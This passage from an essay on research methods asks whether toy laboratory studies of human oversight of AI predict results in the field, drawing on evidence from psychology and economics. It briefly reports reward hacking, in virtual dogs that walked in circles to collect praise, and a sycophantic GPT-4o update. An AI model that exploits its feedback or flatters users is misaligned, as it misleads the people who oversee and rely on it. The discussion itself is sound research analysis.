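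Extra information can help judges or mislead them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people when a case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one was not especially predictive of misconduct. An experiment that leaves out such details can't show which judges would use them well.

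Judges may also have to answer publicly for their mistakes. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many Virginia judges said that releasing someone who then reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. This gives them a reason to be harsh even when they estimate the risk correctly.

A score can change that incentive. For sex offences, Virginia's scores could only authorize longer sentences than before, and only for people with high scores. Yet sentences for these offences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if someone they treated leniently reoffended. Judges might instead have concluded from the scores that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, although the scores only ranked offenders and didn't give a probability of reoffending. An online worker paid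 for correct predictions doesn't need protection from blame, so a laboratory experiment would miss this effect.

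## What psychology and economics found when they checked laboratory results in the field

Psychologists have compared laboratory and field results hundreds of times, on topics such as leadership, aggression and memory. None of these comparisons tests an alignment method, but they give a rough idea of how often a laboratory finding holds in the field.

### Hundreds of effects measured in both settings

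A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question. Some report the average effect for laboratory and field studies separately, so researchers can compare the two. In 1999, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman collected 38 such pairs of averages and found a correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field effects, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Mitchell compared 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.71, or 0.64 with one extreme pair included.

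These correlations mean that topics with large effects in the laboratory tend to have large effects in the field, but the sizes can still differ. If every effect were half as large in the field, the correlation would still be perfect. In Mitchell's data, the average effect was 0.17 in both settings (on a scale where 1 is the maximum), but the differences between paired laboratory and field effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, so they were often as large as the average effect.

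Some effects also changed direction. In the 1999 data, for example, flattery improved people's evaluations of the flatterer in university studies but slightly worsened them in the field. Mitchell found such reversals in 30 of 215 pairs, or 14 percent, and they were much more common when the laboratory effect was small.

| Laboratory effect | Pairs | Correlation with field effect | Changed direction in the field |
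|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 0.20) | 112 | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Medium (0.20 to 0.40) | 66 | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| Large (above 0.40) | 38 | 0.83 | 2.6% |

Some of the reversals are probably noise, since an effect close to zero can change sign by chance. By a rough conversion, the messages about slippery or stable ground in the Elfie experiment had a large effect on people's caution, while the order of the comics had a small effect on ratings. If AI research resembles psychology, the Elfie effect is more likely than the comics effect to keep the same direction in the field.

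The results also varied between subfields. In industrial-organizational psychology, which studies people at work, the correlation was 0.89 and only 2 of 71 effects changed direction. In social psychology, it was 0.53 and 21 of 80 changed direction. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests this is because workplace psychologists often try to reproduce the real setting in the laboratory, while social psychologists try to evoke the same thoughts and feelings with different materials. Most gridworld studies take the second approach.

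However, workplace findings may transfer less well than the correlation of 0.89 indicates. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compares 203 pairs of work-related effects, which averaged 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. The rankings of the effects in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.61. Among the three workplace topics that Mitchell analysed separately, the correlation was lowest, at 0.74, for personnel evaluation and job performance, which is probably the topic closest to rating an AI's work.

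These figures are all probably too optimistic for AI research. They cover only topics that researchers have studied often enough to combine the results, and averaging many studies cancels out the quirks of each one, but most toy findings about AI come from one or two experiments.

### Effects that were never as large as they looked

A result can shrink outside the original study because the setting changed, or because the original estimate was too high. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *RCTs to Scale*. They studied nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, meant to influence behaviour without restricting choice. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two teams that work with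 American government agencies, the average was 1.4 points.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Both groups of trials took place in the field, so artificial tasks can't explain the gap.

Selective publication can inflate an average even when every trial is sound. Suppose a nudge really adds 1.4 points, but each trial is so small that only estimates above 5 points are statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be at least three and a half times the true effect, because the trials with smaller estimates are left out.

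The same thing could easily happen with toy studies of AI, some of which had only ten people per group. If a feedback method looks impressive in such a study but does little in a deployed product, the reason may be that the original result was exaggerated, rather than that the study used a gridworld. Selective publication can also distort rankings, since a method tested in small studies will tend to look better than an equally good one tested in large studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when other teams repeat social and behavioural studies with new data, the effects are typically less than half as large. It therefore makes sense to repeat the toy study with more people before running a field test, which costs much more.

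### The dispute over laboratory games

Economists have argued about external validity mainly through games in which people share money or decide whether to trust each other. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, warned that these games can exaggerate how generous and fair people are. They identified five influences that may differ outside the laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the stakes. Their model adds a moral payoff to a financial one:

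U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

U is how attractive a person finds action a. W is its effect on their wealth, and M is the moral cost or benefit they feel. The stakes are v, the social norms against the action are n, and the amount of scrutiny is s. Suppose a dealer can earn an extra $10 by passing off a worn baseball card as a good one. If cheating feels as bad as losing $4 at a market, where nobody is watching, and $15 in a laboratory, where a researcher is, the dealer will cheat only at the market.

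List had found something similar with experienced sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't require it. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. When buyers couldn't have a card's quality checked or were unlikely to return, dealers gave them little or no better cards for higher offers.

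Scrutiny could affect AI oversight in the same way. Participants in a quiz experiment know that a researcher will grade every answer, so they may check an AI's work more carefully than someone approving their hundredth code change of the week. Contractors who label data for RLHF are an exception, because their employers often check their work too.

The economist Colin Camerer disputed the warning. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, he argued that the five influences matter less than Levitt and List suggested, and that researchers can usually make an experiment more realistic when they need to. He also distinguished what he called the policy view, that an experiment should help forecast behaviour in a particular setting, from the science view, that it should reveal general principles whether or not it matches any particular setting.

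Camerer also wrote that there was "no replicated evidence" that laboratory data in economics fail to generalize to the main features of field data. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) tested the competing claims by reanalysing 12 sets of matched laboratory and field studies from across the social sciences. The rank correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, but they warn that researchers' choices about which studies to match and which comparisons to report could distort this figure.

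The two sides agree more than they appear to. Kessler and Vesterlund point out that Levitt and List expected the direction of laboratory effects to carry over even where the size did not. Kessler and Vesterlund also reject part of Camerer's defence, because a principle that held only in the laboratory would not be general. If an experiment is meant to show how people oversee AI, the direction of its effect should hold in other settings with similar features, though it need not predict the size of the effect in a hospital.

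Researchers can also test whether the same person behaves similarly in the lab and in the field. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports such a test, using seven games about sharing, trusting and contributing money. Participants first reported how often they had helped others in the past, then played the games in another session that week. As they left the final session, they encountered one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. Their choices in the games explained neither what they did in these situations nor the past behavior they had reported.

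This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a game to measure a person's character, but less of one for experiments that compare methods. An interface could help reviewers catch errors in both a quiz and a hospital even if the best reviewers in the quiz weren't the best in the hospital. Quiz results would then be a sound basis for choosing the interface but not the reviewers. Also, whether someone helps a stranger on one occasion is a noisy measure of generosity, so even a good game might predict it poorly.

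Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, calling for more field experiments that bridge the laboratory and ordinary life. Without such experiments, they saw no basis for strong conclusions about generalizability. But in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) argues that it is wrong to treat enthusiasm for field experiments as a rejection of laboratory experiments.

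### What larger payments change

Critics of toy tasks often suspect that people would think harder if the stakes were higher. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an experiment with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some students earned nothing for good performance, some could earn an ordinary laboratory payment, and others could earn a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income.

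The tasks tested four common reasoning errors: ignoring how rare something is, letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, failing to think through hypothetical cases, and trusting the first answer that comes to mind. With the very large payments, students spent 40 percent longer on their answers, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all, and none of the errors came close to disappearing. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition.

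Larger payments can have a clearer effect when people have to give something up. In one study that Levitt and List describe, participants split money with someone else. When the total rose from $10 to $100, the median share they gave away fell from 40 percent to 20 percent. Another study found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40.

These results suggest that money affects how hard people try and what they are willing to sacrifice more than it affects how well they reason. A large enough bonus might persuade someone to check bad code they would otherwise approve because checking is tedious, but someone who can't follow the code will probably still miss the error. In the quiz experiments, the freelancers who earned $15 for each correct answer still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Small stakes are therefore a weak reason to dismiss a toy finding about a reasoning error,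 but a better reason to doubt one about diligence or generosity.

High stakes at work also involve more than money. A participant who gives a wrong answer loses a bonus, while a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis may harm a patient, face a lawsuit and lose the right to practise. In Levitt and List's model, larger payments raise the financial stakes but don't add the moral concern about harming someone if the answer affects nobody else. Researchers could send part of the payment to a charity, so that mistakes cost someone else money, but no ethics board would let them put a patient at risk.

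The Virginia judges also had more to fear from mistaken leniency than from mistaken harshness, whereas most experimental bonuses treat all mistakes alike. Experimenters can copy this imbalance by charging participants more for one kind of mistake, but it is much harder to imitate a public scandal or a career in which one serious error outweighs years of good decisions.

### A defence of artificial tasks

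The best-known defence of unrealistic experiments is the psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Mook argued that many experiments have purposes other than predicting what happens outside the laboratory. They may test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen at all. In one of his examples, an experiment by Harry Harlow, baby monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy even when a bare wire one supplied their milk. The result counts against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers provide food, even though monkeys in the wild never encounter such dummies.

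This defence works well for several of the toy findings about AI. The virtual dogs that walked in circles to collect praise showed that a learner can exploit feedback its trainer meant as guidance. Although no company trains products on a nine-tile garden, the experiment was a fair test, and it contradicted the assumption that people give rewards a learner can safely maximize.

Mook argued that artificial experiments can test a theory without resembling real settings, but this only partly supports a claim to have validated a method. The theory behind debate, for example, assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Researchers can build a quiz in which this is true and check whether debate leads judges to the right answer. A failure would be evidence against the theory, but after a success they would still need to find out separately whether lies are easy to refute in surgery or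 computer security.

Mook's defence that many experiments don't try to predict real-world results fails when a study claims that its method will work in practice. Peng and colleagues made such a claim when they described their mushroom study as validating "real-world applicability". A researcher who says that a method will work in hospitals can't answer criticism by saying that the experiment was never meant to resemble one. Mitchell argues that an organization deciding whether to adopt a programme needs to know how far the direction and size of its effect hold in the field. Even Mook thought that research was ultimately interesting because it helps people understand everyday life.

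### Carrying an effect to a new population

If an effect differs between groups of people, researchers can sometimes predict its average in a new setting. They multiply the effect in each group by that group's share of the new population and add up the results:

effect* = sum over groups of (effect in group × share of group in the new setting)

In the invented example below, two methods of reviewing an AI's advice improve accuracy by different amounts for novices and experts. Novices make up 90 percent of the laboratory sample but 10 percent of the hospital's staff.

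| | Gain for novices | Gain for experts | Average gain in the laboratory | Predicted gain in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 points | 2 points | 11 points | 3 points |
| Method B | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |

Method A works better than method B in the laboratory but worse in the hospital, even though each method has the same effect on novices in both places, and likewise on experts. The groups can also be kinds of case. The earlier calculation of how an oversight aid's value depends on the AI's error rate used the same formula, with right and wrong AI answers as the groups.

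The formula works only if the effect within each group is the same in both settings. In other words, the groups must capture every difference between the settings that changes the effect. If the hospital's experts are so rushed that method A lowers their accuracy by 1 point, its real gain there is 0.3 points:

(0.10 × 12) + (0.90 × −1) = 0.3

Nobody could discover this from the laboratory data, because the experts there weren't rushed. Coppock and Green raise the same difficulty about unmeasured differences between people. Their example is a bribery experiment that researchers ran with Canadian university students in the laboratory and temporary workers in Burkina Faso in the field. It is hard to see how anyone could convincingly reweight the students to resemble the workers.

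Even when the condition holds, the prediction may be imprecise. If a laboratory study has 90 novices and 10 experts, the margin of error for the experts is about three times as wide as for the novices. The hospital prediction then depends mostly on the worse estimate. If the study has no experts at all, the formula can't be used without guessing. Oversight research often has this problem because it rarely recruits experts.

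### Participants who use AI

The formula also assumes that the participants did the task themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects AI-written text. This was a single writing task, and chatbots at the time were less useful for clicking through a gridworld, but AI agents can now operate a web browser.

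*Principles and Guidelines* lists such unsanctioned use among the threats to randomized trials of AI. It is especially damaging when people in the control group, who are supposed to work without AI, use it anyway. Suppose AI help raises accuracy by 20 points and 40 percent of the control group secretly have the same help. The measured benefit will then be only 12 points:

20 × (1 − 0.40) = 12

If participants in an oversight study secretly paste a debate into a chatbot and copy its verdict, the researchers will partly measure how well the chatbot judges debates but report the result as human judgment. The debate experiments found that people and AI judges can respond very differently to the same arguments.

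### Matching claims to evidence

The same guidance contains 33 recommendations, including monitoring participants' AI use and keeping the AI model fixed during a study. For new claims about AI's effects, it recommends a significance threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Several findings described earlier would miss this threshold, including the effect of the crash video on preferences between driving clips (p = 0.015) and the increase in hearts when Meta gave them a small weight (p = 0.034).

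The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but a study would need about 70 percent more participants to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting the same effect. Adding that many participants is affordable for an online game but much less so for a trial with surgeons, so the guidance could push researchers further towards toy tasks unless funders pay for larger field studies. The creators of the guidance acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

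Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, want researchers to state which of four levels their evidence comes from: the model itself, its responses to fixed prompts, its interactions with users, or its use within an organization. For example, two clinics might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other has the model ask about the patient's medications and allergies before answering. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two systems, although the second is probably much safer.

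Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model helps users check its answers. They also tested instructions meant to make models provide such help, using 180 conversations with three leading models. The same instructions raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. A toy study that tests an oversight aid with one model may therefore be weak evidence of how the aid would work with another.

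Evidence from the right level can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, misled because they measured whether users liked the answers.
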